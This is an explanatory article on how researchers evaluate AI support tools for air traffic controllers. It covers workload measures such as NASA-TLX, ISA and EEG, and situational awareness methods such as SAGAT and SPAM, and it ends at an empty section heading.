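# Testing air traffic controllers with and without AI tools: workload, situational awareness, safety and competency

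## What controllers do, and how an AI tool is tested with them

Air traffic controllers are licensed staff on the ground who keep aircraft a safe distance apart and guide them through controlled airspace. Software has long helped them with parts of this work. Developers now offer artificial intelligence (AI) tools that predict traffic, transcribe radio calls, suggest instructions or manage some of the flights. Before a control room uses such a tool, researchers usually ask controllers to handle simulated traffic with and without it. They then compare how hard the controllers worked, how well they understood the traffic and how safe the traffic was.

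In this field, "AI" is used loosely for tools that learn from data, search for a good plan by optimisation, or follow rules that experts wrote down. They all do or help with part of a job that a controller otherwise does alone, by detecting, predicting, advising or acting.

### The controller's task

En route controllers look after flights during the climb, the cruise and the first part of the descent. They speak little to each flight. In the simplest case, according to *The Area Controller* on SKYbrary, an online aviation safety reference, there are only two calls, when the aircraft arrives on the frequency and when it leaves. Controllers spend much of the rest of their time scanning the radar display, looking at each aircraft for a second or two and trying to check every one at least once a minute. When they find a problem, they work out a plan, issue the instructions and go back to scanning.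 They normally work like this for an hour or two before a break.

One working position cannot handle all the traffic over a large area, so control centres divide their airspace into sectors. The number of sectors depends on the size of the airspace, the amount and complexity of the traffic they expect, and the weather. A controller's licence lists the sectors they may work in.

Two people usually share a sector. The radar controller, whom many sources call the executive controller, talks to the pilots and gives them instructions. The planner controller agrees with neighbouring sectors how each flight will enter and leave, and looks ahead for problems. SKYbrary's *Executive and Planner Controller* gives the example of a flight that wants to climb to 40,000 feet. Before the pilot calls in, the planner sees that another aircraft already occupies that height at the same exit point, and that a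 third will cross the flight's path at 36,000 feet. The planner therefore sets the exit height at 38,000 feet and advises the radar controller to stop the climb at 34,000 feet for now. Some minutes later, the radar controller notices that the aircraft is climbing fast enough to clear the crossing traffic, and the two agree to let it continue to 38,000 feet.

Neither controller normally outranks the other. *Section 10. Team Position Responsibilities*, in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rulebook, likewise makes the whole team responsible for the sector and draws no absolute line between the positions. The two also have an informal habit of checking each other's work, which catches many slips. A tool that changes one controller's job can therefore change how much the other's work is checked.

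Both work to the same separation minima. In en route airspace these are typically 5 nautical miles (NM, about 9 kilometres) sideways or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. Either is enough, so separation is lost only when both distances fall short at once. The figures vary with place and equipment. For the main US en route system, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* requires 5 miles below 60,000 feet and 10 miles at or above it, but allows 3 miles in designated areas with good radar cover, up to 23,000 feet. Airservices Australia, the Australian provider, doubles the vertical minimum above 29,000 feet except where special reduced minima apply. US rules also keep an aircraft 2.5 miles from the sector boundary in most en route airspace, unless the controllers on both sides have coordinated.

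### Spotting and resolving a conflict

Two aircraft are in conflict when their present paths will lead to a loss of separation, meaning that they will come closer than the minima allow. To find conflicts, the controller first picks out aircraft at the same height, then discards the pairs that clearly cannot meet, and estimates how close the remaining pairs will come.

SKYbrary's *Conflict Detection* gives an example of such a pair. Aircraft A is 100 NM from the point where the two tracks cross and has a ground speed of 400 knots (nautical miles per hour), so it will get there in 15 minutes. Aircraft B is 120 NM from the point but is 60 knots faster, so it gains 1 NM on A every minute. When A reaches the crossing point, B will be 5 NM short of it.

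That looks like exactly the minimum, but the gap goes on shrinking for a little while. Suppose that the tracks cross at a right angle. If *t* is the time in hours after A passes the crossing point, the distance *d* between the two aircraft is given by

*d*² = (400*t*)² + (5 − 460*t*)²

and this is smallest about 22 seconds later, when *d* is 3.3 NM. Unless somebody acts, the pair will lose separation in about a quarter of an hour.

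The controller can resolve the conflict in several ways, and SKYbrary's *Conflict Solving* describes the drawbacks of each. One aircraft can change height by 1,000 feet for a few minutes if the level is free and the aircraft can climb or its crew accepts a less efficient lower level. The controller can also turn B to pass behind A, which controllers call vectoring. SKYbrary's *Basic Controller Techniques* notes that a small change of heading is often enough, though a turn usually adds distance. The controller can instead change an aircraft's speed. If B slows by 20 knots straight away, it will be 10 NM short of the crossing point when A gets there, and the closest approach rises to 6.7 NM. B keeps its route and height, but the gap takes time to open, and the controller has to keep checking that the pilots comply and that the wind does not close it. Sending one aircraft directly to a later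 point on its route may solve the problem and shorten the flight, but it requires a call to the next sector and may create a new conflict elsewhere.

There is often more than one right answer, so software can give sound advice that differs from what the controller had in mind.

Detection is arguably the harder part of the work, according to SKYbrary, and resolution is fairly straightforward once the controller has seen the problem. The textbook pair above is an easy case. A climbing aircraft needs a check at every height it will pass through. Strong winds can make a normally slower type of aircraft the faster one over the ground. Pilots who steer around storms are hard to predict, and a controller who has just taken over from a colleague may miss a near conflict that the colleague forgot to mention. Partly for these reasons, training aims for more than the minimum separation. *Human-in-the-Loop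 Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how trainees at the British provider NATS learn to direct traffic so that, wherever possible, it stays safe even if they issue no further instructions.

### What AI tools take over

Most control rooms already have some computer help with conflicts. One common function compares the predicted paths of all flights and marks the pairs that will come too close. Another lets the controller try out an instruction before giving it. Carvell and colleagues write that no system in operation automates the decision itself. They also write that today's tools show conflicts and predicted paths without suggesting what to do, which is generally true, although SKYbrary mentions conflict tools that may propose a heading. The *ARGOS Factsheet* from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes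 current aids as limited to detecting conflicts and says a successor at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre will also offer solutions.

The newer tools differ in how much of the scan, plan and execute loop they take on. The most basic ones only highlight aircraft. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of an "attention guidance" function that put coloured circles around aircraft that met one of a few set conditions, such as a conflict within the next five minutes. Predictive tools go further and warn of problems that are about to develop. One example is APSARA, a machine-learning assistant for controllers who run an airfield remotely from camera images. It flags risks such as wind shear or an aircraft entering a runway by mistake. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) reviews APSARA and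 about a dozen other assistants.

Advisory tools suggest an instruction, and the controller decides whether to give it. The European JARVIS project has tested one for resolving conflicts, according to Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants*. Speech tools process radio calls. Pilots repeat each instruction back to the controller, who can miss a mistake in the readback when the frequency is busy. Corry (2026), in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol*, lists a November 2026 demonstration of software that transcribes speech and picks out such errors. Highlighting and speech recognition are probably the closest to routine use in Europe. SESAR JU's *SDO 4*, part of the EU air traffic research partnership's deployment plan, lists both among the aids that providers are to introduce.

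The most autonomous tools handle selected flights themselves. CODA, a research prototype for en route control, estimates the controller's workload, stress and fatigue from brain activity and other body signals. It combines these estimates with the state of the traffic and uses a decision tree to choose between no automation, partial delegation and full delegation. It can then manage non-critical aircraft while the controller handles the rest. EUROCONTROL envisages a similar split at Maastricht, with full automation of separation in basic traffic and support for the controller in complex traffic. One AI tool is already past the trial stage, as the FAA began introducing it at Washington-area airports in 2026 (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

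Developers can check many of these tools without a controller, for example by feeding recorded traffic to a conflict detector and counting its hits and false alarms. But a tool can perform its own task well and still leave its user worse off. Causse and colleagues describe a cockpit assistant that tracked a pilot's gaze and gave a spoken alert when the pilot had neglected an instrument. In a simulator, it drew five professional pilots' eyes back to the instruments, but their workload and their deviations from the correct speed rose slightly in the easier landings. A second assistant, HARVIS, helped seven pilots decide sooner and more accurately when to abandon an unstable approach. It did not significantly reduce their mental workload, and the trial pointed to a risk of complacency.

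These trials were very small and used pilots, so they show that the problem exists but give little indication of how large it would be in a control room. The same reasoning applies to controllers, who keep a picture of the traffic in mind by scanning the display. If the tool does the searching, that picture may fade. Hunger and colleagues consider this especially serious where no second controller is present to notice a critical situation. Only a trial with human operators can detect this effect.

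### A real-time simulation from briefing to debriefing

In a real-time simulation, controllers sit at a realistic working position and handle simulated aircraft that move at normal speed. In 2023, for example, Hunger and colleagues ran an exercise at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) to find out whether one controller with support tools could do the work of two. The exercise took three days for each pair of controllers.

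The first day was for preparation. The researchers explained the purpose and the scenarios, handed out a first questionnaire and briefed the controllers on the sector, which was new to them. The controllers then practised on the ordinary system and on the one with the tools. Without that practice, the first measurements would mostly reflect controllers learning to use the systems. The measured runs took place over the next two days. Some were baseline runs, without the tools under test, and others were tool runs, which European reports call solution scenarios. Each run lasted an hour, but the researchers analysed only 47 minutes of it because traffic takes time to build up at the start and fade out at the end.

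Staff called pseudo-pilots answer the controller's instructions and make the simulated aircraft carry them out, while other staff play the controllers of neighbouring sectors. They also follow a script of events, in which a pilot might ask for a different height, deliberately read an instruction back wrongly, climb at the wrong rate or report a sick passenger. The DLR team tied most events to a time window rather than a particular aircraft. This made the events harder to recognise from one run to the next and let the pseudo-pilots adapt to what the controller had just done.

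Some trials replace these helpers with automation. In the JARVIS experiment, eight licensed controllers with more than ten years' experience each worked for three days with automated pilots and automated neighbouring sectors. ATC Network's *EUROCONTROL MUAC marks significant milestone in student air traffic controller training* reports that Maastricht's training unit now uses speech recognition to reduce the input it needs from simulator pilots. Automation reduces the staff needed and makes runs more consistent, but a human pseudo-pilot can probably improvise better when a controller does something unexpected.

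During a run, the simulator logs the position, speed and height of every aircraft, the agreements with neighbouring sectors, and the number and length of radio calls. At DLR, the controllers also rated their workload from 1 to 5 when a prompt appeared on the screen every three minutes, and the system recorded how long they took to respond. They filled in longer questionnaires after the runs and another at the end of the exercise. Many trials add a debriefing, in which the controllers talk through what happened. They can explain, for example, whether an aircraft turned late because they had overlooked the conflict or because they were waiting on purpose, which the recorded track does not show.

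Researchers use this material to judge mental workload, situational awareness and safety. Mental workload is the share of a particular controller's mental capacity that the task takes up. It differs from task load, which is the demand that the traffic and procedures place on whoever is working the sector. Situational awareness means perceiving what is in the traffic, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Collisions are too rare to occur in a few hours of simulation, so researchers assess safety by counting more frequent events that they believe are related to collisions, above all separation losses.

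Licensing rules treat competency as the combination of skills, knowledge and attitudes needed to do the job to a set standard. At NATS, instructors grade trainees in six areas: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. A trial that compares two ways of working does not by itself assess the competency of the controllers who took part.

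## Mental workload: what it is and how it is measured

Two controllers can handle the same traffic equally safely while one of them has far more attention to spare. Suppose a novice and a veteran each take over an identical sector with twelve aircraft in it. At that moment their task load is identical. Twelve aircraft form 66 pairs, and the novice has to compare many of them to find the two or three that could conflict. The veteran knows where the routes cross and which flights tend to climb slowly, and can dismiss most pairs at a glance. Both may keep every aircraft separated, but if a pilot reports a sick passenger, the veteran has attention free for it and the novice may not.

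After a few minutes, the veteran and the novice no longer have the same task load. The veteran has stopped one aircraft's climb early, so a conflict never develops. The novice has waited, and now has to turn two aircraft and make several extra calls. Researchers can fix the traffic that enters a simulated sector, but the controller's own decisions affect the task load that follows.

Effort, stress and fatigue are related to workload but differ from it. Effort is the capacity a controller puts in, which can be more than the traffic requires, for example when the controller offers pilots shorter routes. Stress is a reaction to pressure, and can be high in light traffic if an examiner is watching. Fatigue builds up over hours and does not go away when the traffic thins out. It probably reduces the controller's capacity, so twelve aircraft would take up a larger share of it at the end of a night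 shift than at the start.

In *Power law model for subjective mental workload*, Fürstenau and Radüntz (2021) note that the field has no single agreed definition of workload. They treat it as the cost to the operator of reaching a particular level of performance, which is close to effort. In *Fatigue Instantaneous Self-Assessment (F-ISA)*, Hamann and Carstengerdes (2020) at DLR developed a separate short rating for mental fatigue.

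Performance alone is a poor guide to workload. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* that controllers maintain their performance by working harder as the task gets harder. SKYbrary's *Secondary Tasks* adds that a lapse in monitoring or planning may have no consequences for many minutes. Researchers therefore ask controllers how heavy their workload feels, time their responses to small extra tasks, or record their speech, eyes and brain activity.

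### The NASA Task Load Index

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which controllers usually fill in after a run. NASA developed it in the 1980s over three years and more than 40 experiments. In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland drew on 16 experiments and ten candidate factors. An earlier version had nine scales. The developers dropped fatigue because it proved irrelevant to workload, and found that stress largely duplicated frustration. The final version has six scales, three for what the task demands and three for how the person and the task interact.

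The controller rates each scale by marking a line divided into 20 equal intervals, and the software converts the mark to a number from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high. The performance line runs from good to poor, so a high mark there means the controller thinks the run went badly. NASA's instructions warn that this order has confused some people.

The controller then sees the scales in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload of the task. Six scales make 15 pairs. The number of times that the controller picks a scale, from 0 to 5, becomes its weight *w*, and the overall score combines the weights with the ratings *r*:

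score = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

The figures below are invented, for a controller who has just finished a busy baseline run.

| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching did the task take? | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity did it take? | 10 | 0 | 0 |
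| Temporal demand | How much time pressure did you feel? | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | How successful were you? (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | How hard did you have to work? | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | How insecure, irritated or stressed did you feel? | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Total | | | 15 | 975 |

The weighted score is 975 / 15 = 65. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and just add or average the six ratings (Pahr and Di Bartolomeo, 2025, *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*). The plain average here is 49, which is lower than the weighted score mainly because physical demand now counts as much as mental demand.

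The choice between the weighted score and the plain average can reverse a finding. Suppose the same controller repeats the run with an AI tool that finds conflicts but also gives many needless alerts. Mental demand falls from 80 to 60, frustration rises from 40 to 70, and the other ratings stay the same. The tool then appears to reduce workload on the weighted score, which drops from 65 to 60, but to increase it slightly on the plain average, which rises from 49 to 51.

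Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023) object to both versions in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*. Ratings are ordinal if they only show order, so 60 is more than 40, but the gap between them need not equal the gap between 40 and 20. Ratings are interval if equal gaps mean equal differences, which averaging requires. Bolton and colleagues found that each of the six scales can usually be treated as interval for a group, but only as ordinal for an individual, so averaging the mental demand ratings of a dozen controllers is usually defensible. Their results suggest that combining the six scales into one score is meaningless by either method, and they recommend analysing each scale separately.

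One practical argument for the index is that, according to NASA, its combined score varies substantially less between raters than a single overall rating does. De Winter's *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* argues that constructs such as workload are meant to predict and need not reflect an empirical reality. On this view, a total score is acceptable if it helps predict, for example, who will make errors, but the evidence that it does is weak.

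In a trial of a tool, the objection matters most when the scales move in opposite directions, as in the example. If all six ratings fall, any weighted total falls too. Reporting the six ratings separately takes no extra work and shows readers which case applies. The results also depend on how researchers draw the scales and round the marks, according to Taylor's *Tipping the Scales* and the conference paper *Design Matters* (2025). Scores from different trials may therefore not be comparable even when the formula is the same.

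Researchers also have to decide whether to collect one set of weights or two. NASA advises collecting new weights for a distinctly different task, but not for easier and harder versions of the same one. An AI tool that highlights a few aircraft probably changes the task little, but one that handles half the flights turns part of the controller's job into supervision, so the old weights may no longer fit.

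### Instantaneous Self-Assessment

A questionnaire at the end of a run relies on memory and cannot show when the hard moments came. With Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA), controllers rate their workload during the run instead. SKYbrary's *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* describes the original equipment, which a British air traffic control evaluation unit developed. Each working position has a box with five buttons and a small light. The light flashes, usually every two minutes, and the controller presses the button that matches their workload at that moment.

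A rating of 1 means there is nothing to do and the work is rather boring. At 2, there is more than enough time for everything. At 3, the controller is busy but could keep going continuously. At 4, non-essential tasks are suffering and the controller could not keep going for very long. At 5, the controller is falling behind and losing track of the full picture. Fürstenau and Radüntz caution that the steps may not be equal in size, so a fall from 5 to 4 may matter more than one from 3 to 2.

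The time a controller takes to answer is a secondary-task measure, meaning that their speed on a small extra task shows how much capacity the main job leaves. A controller with attention to spare might press the button after two seconds, and one handling a difficult conflict after ten. After 20 seconds the light goes out and the system records a missed answer. Response time can reveal strain before it shows in the traffic. Unlike the ratings, it also has a true zero, so ten seconds is five times as long as two. However, an answer may also be late for other reasons, such as a long radio call or a new tool that draws the controller's eyes to another part of the screen.

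Controllers under heavy pressure tend to ignore the light, so missed answers fall in the busiest minutes, and leaving them out can make the average workload look too low. For example, if the ratings for ten prompts over 20 minutes are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, none, none, 4, 3 and 3, the eight answers average 3.6. Counting the two missed answers as 5, on the assumption that they reflect overload, raises the average to 3.9. According to SKYbrary, the maximum is more valuable than the average in any case, because most runs start and end quietly.

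Asking people to rate their workload during a task may disturb their work. Tattersall and Foord (1996), in *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload*, had people give ratings while following a moving target with a joystick. The ratings agreed reasonably well with ratings given afterwards, with heart rate variability and with tracking accuracy. But tracking got worse while people were answering, whether they spoke or pressed a button. In a EUROCONTROL comparison using an air traffic control task, performance fell slightly with keyboard answers and did not fall with spoken ones. Even a brief distraction worsens joystick tracking, so the effect on controllers is probably smaller than in the 1996 study. The effect also matters less in a comparison if the prompts disturb the baseline run and the tool run equally.

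### Radio calls and eye movements

Radio calls are easy to record and require no extra work from the controller. In Fürstenau and Radüntz's simulation at DLR, 21 people, most of them approach controllers, guided 25 to 55 arriving aircraft an hour to a medium-sized German airport. The participants rated their workload on the ISA scale every five minutes.

The study's model assumes that people have limited mental resources, so that workload climbs towards a ceiling as traffic grows. For *n* aircraft an hour, it predicts an average rating of

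ISA = 5 / (1 + 4e^(−*n*/25.2))

which gives about 2.0 at 25 aircraft and 3.4 at 55. Radio calls have a ceiling of their own. If the controller speaks for four seconds, the pilot replies for four and a one-second pause follows, an hour has room for only 400 calls. The matching formula predicts about 200 calls an hour at the lowest traffic rate and 340 at the highest. Traffic more than doubles, but calls rise by only about two-thirds. The averages across all participants agreed closely with the predictions, although individuals differed widely.

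Fürstenau and Radüntz classify radio calls as task load, which seems right because a novice and a veteran might make the same number of calls with very different amounts of attention left over. The count also levels off at high workload, just when overload becomes a concern. It can also mislead when a tool changes how controllers communicate. If data-link text messages replace some calls, the count falls even if the controller has just as much to think about.

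Eye tracking uses a camera at the screen to record where the controller looks, how wide the pupils are, and how often and for how long the eyes close. In the 2025 study, Navia and colleagues recruited 24 university students with no experience of air traffic control and gave them an hour's practice. Each student then worked six 16-minute scenarios, each with 6 or 12 aircraft at a time and one of three levels of airspace complexity. The students rated their workload every two minutes on a 1-to-7 version of ISA and filled in the NASA-TLX after each scenario.

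With 12 aircraft, both kinds of rating rose and the students blinked less often and more briefly. Their pupils widened by only about 1% on average, from 3.41 to 3.44 millimetres, but the change was consistent enough across people to be statistically clear. Ahlstrom and Friedman-Berg, in earlier work that Navia and colleagues cite, had found a widening of 0.012 millimetres per aircraft. At that rate, the students' pupils would have widened more than twice as much. Pupil size did not change with airspace complexity, although the students' own ratings did.

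According to the paper's abstract, blink rate and pupil size explain up to 94% of the variance in workload. This overstates the result. The corresponding figure in the results section is a rank correlation of −0.94 between the number of blinks and the ISA ratings, calculated from the averages for the six scenarios. With only six scenarios, this means that ranking them by blinks gives the reverse of ranking them by workload, except that two neighbours are swapped. This is good evidence that blinking varies with workload across scenarios, but it is little evidence of whether blinks could reveal one controller's workload in a given minute.

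The study also examined two planned conflicts in one of the busiest scenarios. Only 8 of the 24 students solved the easier one, which involved two aircraft. Those who succeeded had looked at the pair for 36 seconds in total, compared with 16 seconds for those who failed, so the students who failed did so mostly because they did not notice the conflict. In the harder conflict, which involved three aircraft, the students who failed had looked slightly longer than those who succeeded (82 seconds against 69) but had given fewer instructions. They had seen the conflict but had not found a solution. A long looking time can therefore indicate either good monitoring or difficulty finding a solution, depending on the situation.

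These students were an extreme case of the novice with twelve aircraft, since most of them lost separation in a simple conflict. Navia and colleagues expect experienced controllers to report less workload in the same scenarios and to scan more efficiently. They also note that fatigue usually makes people blink more often and for longer, the opposite of what heavy traffic did here. In a controller who is both tired and busy, the two effects might partly cancel out.

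### Brain activity, and an index that switched automation on

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a task gets harder, slow theta waves (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second) tend to strengthen at the front of the head, while alpha waves, which are somewhat faster, tend to weaken further back. The frequencies and the size of the changes vary between people, so an EEG measure of workload usually has to be calibrated for each person.

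*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) describes one procedure for measuring workload with EEG. Each participant wore nine electrodes and first handled two three-minute traffic samples, one easy and one hard. The researchers set the theta and alpha bands for each person from that person's own alpha frequency. They removed the effect of eye blinks, cut the recording into overlapping two-second pieces, discarded those spoiled by movement or speech, and measured the strength of the waves in the rest.

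A statistical procedure picked out the signals *f* that best separated the easy sample from the hard one, and gave each a weight *w*. During the real run, the system calculated

*y* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*

eight times a second, where *b* is a constant from the calibration, and averaged the result over 30 seconds. The last step was a personal threshold, above which the system classed workload as high. On the calibration samples this method sorted easy from hard correctly about 75% of the time, where guessing would manage about 50%.

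The trial involved twelve student controllers at the end of their three-year training at ENAC, the French civil aviation school. Each worked two 15-minute scenarios that began with five easy minutes and ended with five hard ones. In one scenario, the system changed the radar display whenever the index crossed the threshold. It showed only critical alerts, highlighted the aircraft calling on the radio, made collision warnings more striking and hid aircraft irrelevant to the sector. In the other, the system recorded the index but did not change the display.

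The help came on more often in the hard periods than in the easy ones. When it was available, the EEG index was lower in the hard periods (p = 0.04), and the students used the interface faster over the whole scenario (p = 0.045). Their NASA-TLX workload scores were also lower, but not significantly (p = 0.068). The questionnaire covered the whole 15 minutes, including the easy periods, which may have diluted a real effect.

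This study was an early demonstration that a system could respond to a controller's brain activity in a fairly realistic simulation, and CODA follows the same general idea. It does not establish that the EEG trigger caused the benefit, because no participants used the improved display all the time or at random moments, and a less cluttered screen may be easier to use whenever it appears. The index was also both the trigger and one of the main outcomes, and the change in the display could have altered the brain signals without changing workload.

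Later studies report far better detection. Li, Zhu and Shao (2024), in *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors*, tested 41 licensed controllers and detected workload level with 100% accuracy in 34 of them and at least 98.6% in the others. But every controller worked the half-hour scenarios in the same order, chosen because it made the EEG data easiest to tell apart. EEG signals can drift over a long session as people tire and electrodes settle, so the software may learn to recognise when the data was recorded as much as the workload. Shao, Li and Sun (2024), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Detection Based on EEG Signals*, used the same fixed order and then split the data at random into sets for training and testing the software. If data from the same few minutes ended up in both the training and testing sets, the test was easier than it looks.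 A fairer test would vary the order and try the software on a new day.

Calibration is also a practical burden in a control room. Radüntz developed a different EEG index that reportedly needs no retraining for new people or tasks once it has been calibrated. In the DLR simulation, the index correlated significantly with participants' ISA ratings.

### When the measures disagree

These methods often do not rise and fall together, as they should if they all measured the same thing. *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload* (Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2015) found that the measures respond to workload but diverge from one another, and advised caution in using them, especially for individual operators. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) reviews more of the evidence, including a comparison in which ratings and readings from five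 kinds of physiological sensor were largely independent of one another. Heart rate variability, which should fall as workload rises, has gone up with task demand in some studies and down in others.

Workload ratings do not reliably match performance either. Matthews and colleagues list ten comparisons, from simulated driving to long watch-keeping tasks, in which higher workload ratings should have gone with worse performance. The link was clear in only four, and the strongest correlation was −0.35. People's ratings of their own performance were clearly linked to their actual performance in seven of the ten.

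Workload ratings and performance may diverge partly because they respond to different features of a task. Yeh and Wickens (1984), in *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?*, concluded from three experiments that ratings depend more on how many tasks a person is doing at once, and are less sensitive than performance to competition between tasks for the same mental resources. They also found that factors that lead people to invest more effort improve performance and raise ratings. A controller might therefore report a higher workload with an AI tool because it adds something to watch, yet control traffic better with it.

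Matthews and colleagues conclude that poor measurement only partly explains the disagreement. They suggest two ways forward. Researchers can set aside the question of what a scale measures and use whichever one predicts an outcome that matters, such as errors or the ability to take on another task. Or they can accept that "workload" covers several things, including a person's own sense of strain and the state of the brain, and develop a proper measure of each.

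Researchers cannot treat any single reading as the controller's true workload. The evidence is somewhat better for changes within one person than for differences between people, which favours trials in which the same controllers work with and without the tool. If their ratings, response times and EEG measures of workload all fall, it is fairly safe to conclude that the tool lightens the work. If only one falls, it is more accurate to report that change than to claim lower workload. Researchers should choose the main measure before the trial so that they cannot pick the one with the most favourable result afterwards.

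### Why lower workload is not always better

A fall in workload, even when measured well, may not improve performance, which tends to suffer both when events come too fast and when hardly anything happens. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a US review of human factors in air traffic control, cites research on errors in low to moderately complex traffic and argues that underload deserves as much study as overload. These errors show that light traffic does not guarantee safety, but they do not prove that a quiet hour is more dangerous than a busy one, because controllers may spend more of their time in such traffic.

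A controller with little to do can scan the traffic more slowly, look away for longer or think about something else. Yet a conflict can develop as quickly on a quiet night as in the morning rush. Short simulator runs are poorly suited to detecting this loss of attention because it gets worse over long periods of monitoring.

The benefit of a tool therefore depends on the controller's initial workload. Lowering the ISA rating from 5 to 3 helps a controller who was losing track of the traffic, but lowering it from 2 to 1 takes a controller from relaxed to bored and may make a lapse more likely. This is why Aricò and colleagues wanted their display changes to stay off when workload was low. Average ratings can hide where the reduction occurs. A tool that takes over routine flights may remove most of the work in quiet periods but very little at peaks, when the remaining aircraft are the difficult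 ones.

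## Situational awareness: what it is and how it is measured

Controllers say they "have the picture" when they know what the traffic in their sector is doing and where it is heading. A tool that takes over part of the scanning may make a controller less busy but also less aware of the traffic, so researchers measure situational awareness separately from workload.

Most of these studies use a definition that the American human factors researcher Mica Endsley published in 1988. *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, a 2003 review for EUROCONTROL by Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson, quotes it. The definition describes situational awareness as perceiving "the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehending their meaning, and projecting "their status in the near future". Endsley treats these as three levels.

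In the earlier example, aircraft A and B are on tracks that cross at a right angle. At the level of perception, the controller has noticed that they are at the same height and that their ground speeds are 400 and 460 knots. Comprehension means putting those facts together to see that B is further from the crossing point but is catching up, so the pair needs watching. Projection means expecting the two to pass about 3 NM apart in a quarter of an hour unless somebody acts.

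Awareness can fail at any of these levels. A controller may misread B's speed, read it correctly but not connect it to A, or connect the two but mistake the 5 NM gap at the crossing point for the closest approach.

In Endsley's model, awareness is separate from the decision that follows it, so a controller can foresee a conflict perfectly and still choose a bad heading. Jeannot and colleagues also cite a definition by Dominguez and others, which describes awareness as a continuous cycle in which the controller's current picture guides where they look next. Errors can therefore persist, because a controller who believes that a pair of aircraft is safe has little reason to look at it again.

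### Awareness, attention, memory and workload

Attention is the capacity a controller directs at something, and awareness is what the controller knows as a result. More attention does not always produce more awareness. In the student experiment by Navia and colleagues, participants who failed to solve the three-aircraft conflict had looked at it slightly longer than those who solved it.

Memory differs from situational awareness in two ways. A controller may accurately remember that a flight was at 34,000 feet but not know that it has since climbed. A controller can also have good situational awareness without memorising every detail, because much of the information is on the screen. Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) point out in *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance in En Route Air Traffic* that a controller need not remember an aircraft's call sign, only where to find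 it.

Workload and situational awareness affect each other, but higher workload can accompany either better or worse awareness. Scanning more often takes effort and improves awareness, while an overloaded controller has no attention left to keep up with changes in the traffic. A bored controller may also lose track of the traffic. A tool that lowers workload could therefore improve awareness or harm it, and a workload score alone will not show which.

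### Asking controllers about the traffic

The most direct test is to ask controllers about the traffic and check their answers. In Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the simulation freezes at an unpredictable moment and the screens go blank. The controller answers questions about the traffic from memory, and then the simulation resumes. Researchers compare the answers with the true state of the simulation and calculate the percentage correct, preferably for each level of situational awareness separately.

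Durso and colleagues tried a version of SAGAT on twelve FAA instructors, who had worked in air traffic control for almost 19 years on average. In one half-hour run, the traffic froze six times. Each time, the controller turned from the radar display to a laptop and answered one question. Three questions were about the present, such as which of two named flights was lower, and three were about the future, such as whether two flights would become traffic for each other. Each question offered two answers, so someone who guessed would get all three questions of either kind right one time in eight. Trials need many more questions to score an individual reliably.

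The same research group had developed an alternative, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the traffic keeps moving and the display stays visible. A researcher phones the controller and asks the same kind of question. The time the controller takes to pick up the phone is used to measure workload, and the time between the question and the answer is used to measure awareness. A controller who has already noticed that two flights will conflict can say so at once, while one who has not must first find them and compare their heights and routes. The instructors took almost 10 seconds to answer the phone and another 4 to answer the question.

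Controllers get credit in SPAM for knowing where to look. The method doesn't require freezing the simulation, and the guide *Situation Presence Assessment Method (SPAM)* suggests that researchers could use it during a real shift, with extreme care and only if the traffic allows. But controllers can put off answering until they have a quiet moment, so the questions tend to miss the busiest minutes, when awareness is most likely to suffer.

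*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared how often SAGAT and SPAM detected differences in awareness that theory predicted, such as between two displays. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64%. These results favour SAGAT, but Endsley developed it, and studies that find the expected difference are more likely to be published.

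The choice of questions can matter as much as the choice of method. Durso and colleagues counted how many instructions each controller still had to give at the end of a run to get every flight safely out of the sector. In the SAGAT run, controllers who correctly answered more questions about the future had fewer instructions left, while those who correctly answered more about the present had more left. Four controllers who did well only on the present had an average of 24 left, compared with 8 for the two who did well only on the future.

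Those groups are tiny and the analysis used a lenient statistical threshold, so the result is only suggestive. It is plausible, though, because a controller absorbed in what the aircraft are doing now may plan less. In the SPAM run, correct answers about the present correlated with better marks from an expert observer, so knowledge of the present was not simply a handicap. A tool that puts more detail on the screen might raise scores for the present and lower them for the future, and a single total score would hide both changes.

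### Ratings, observers and planted errors

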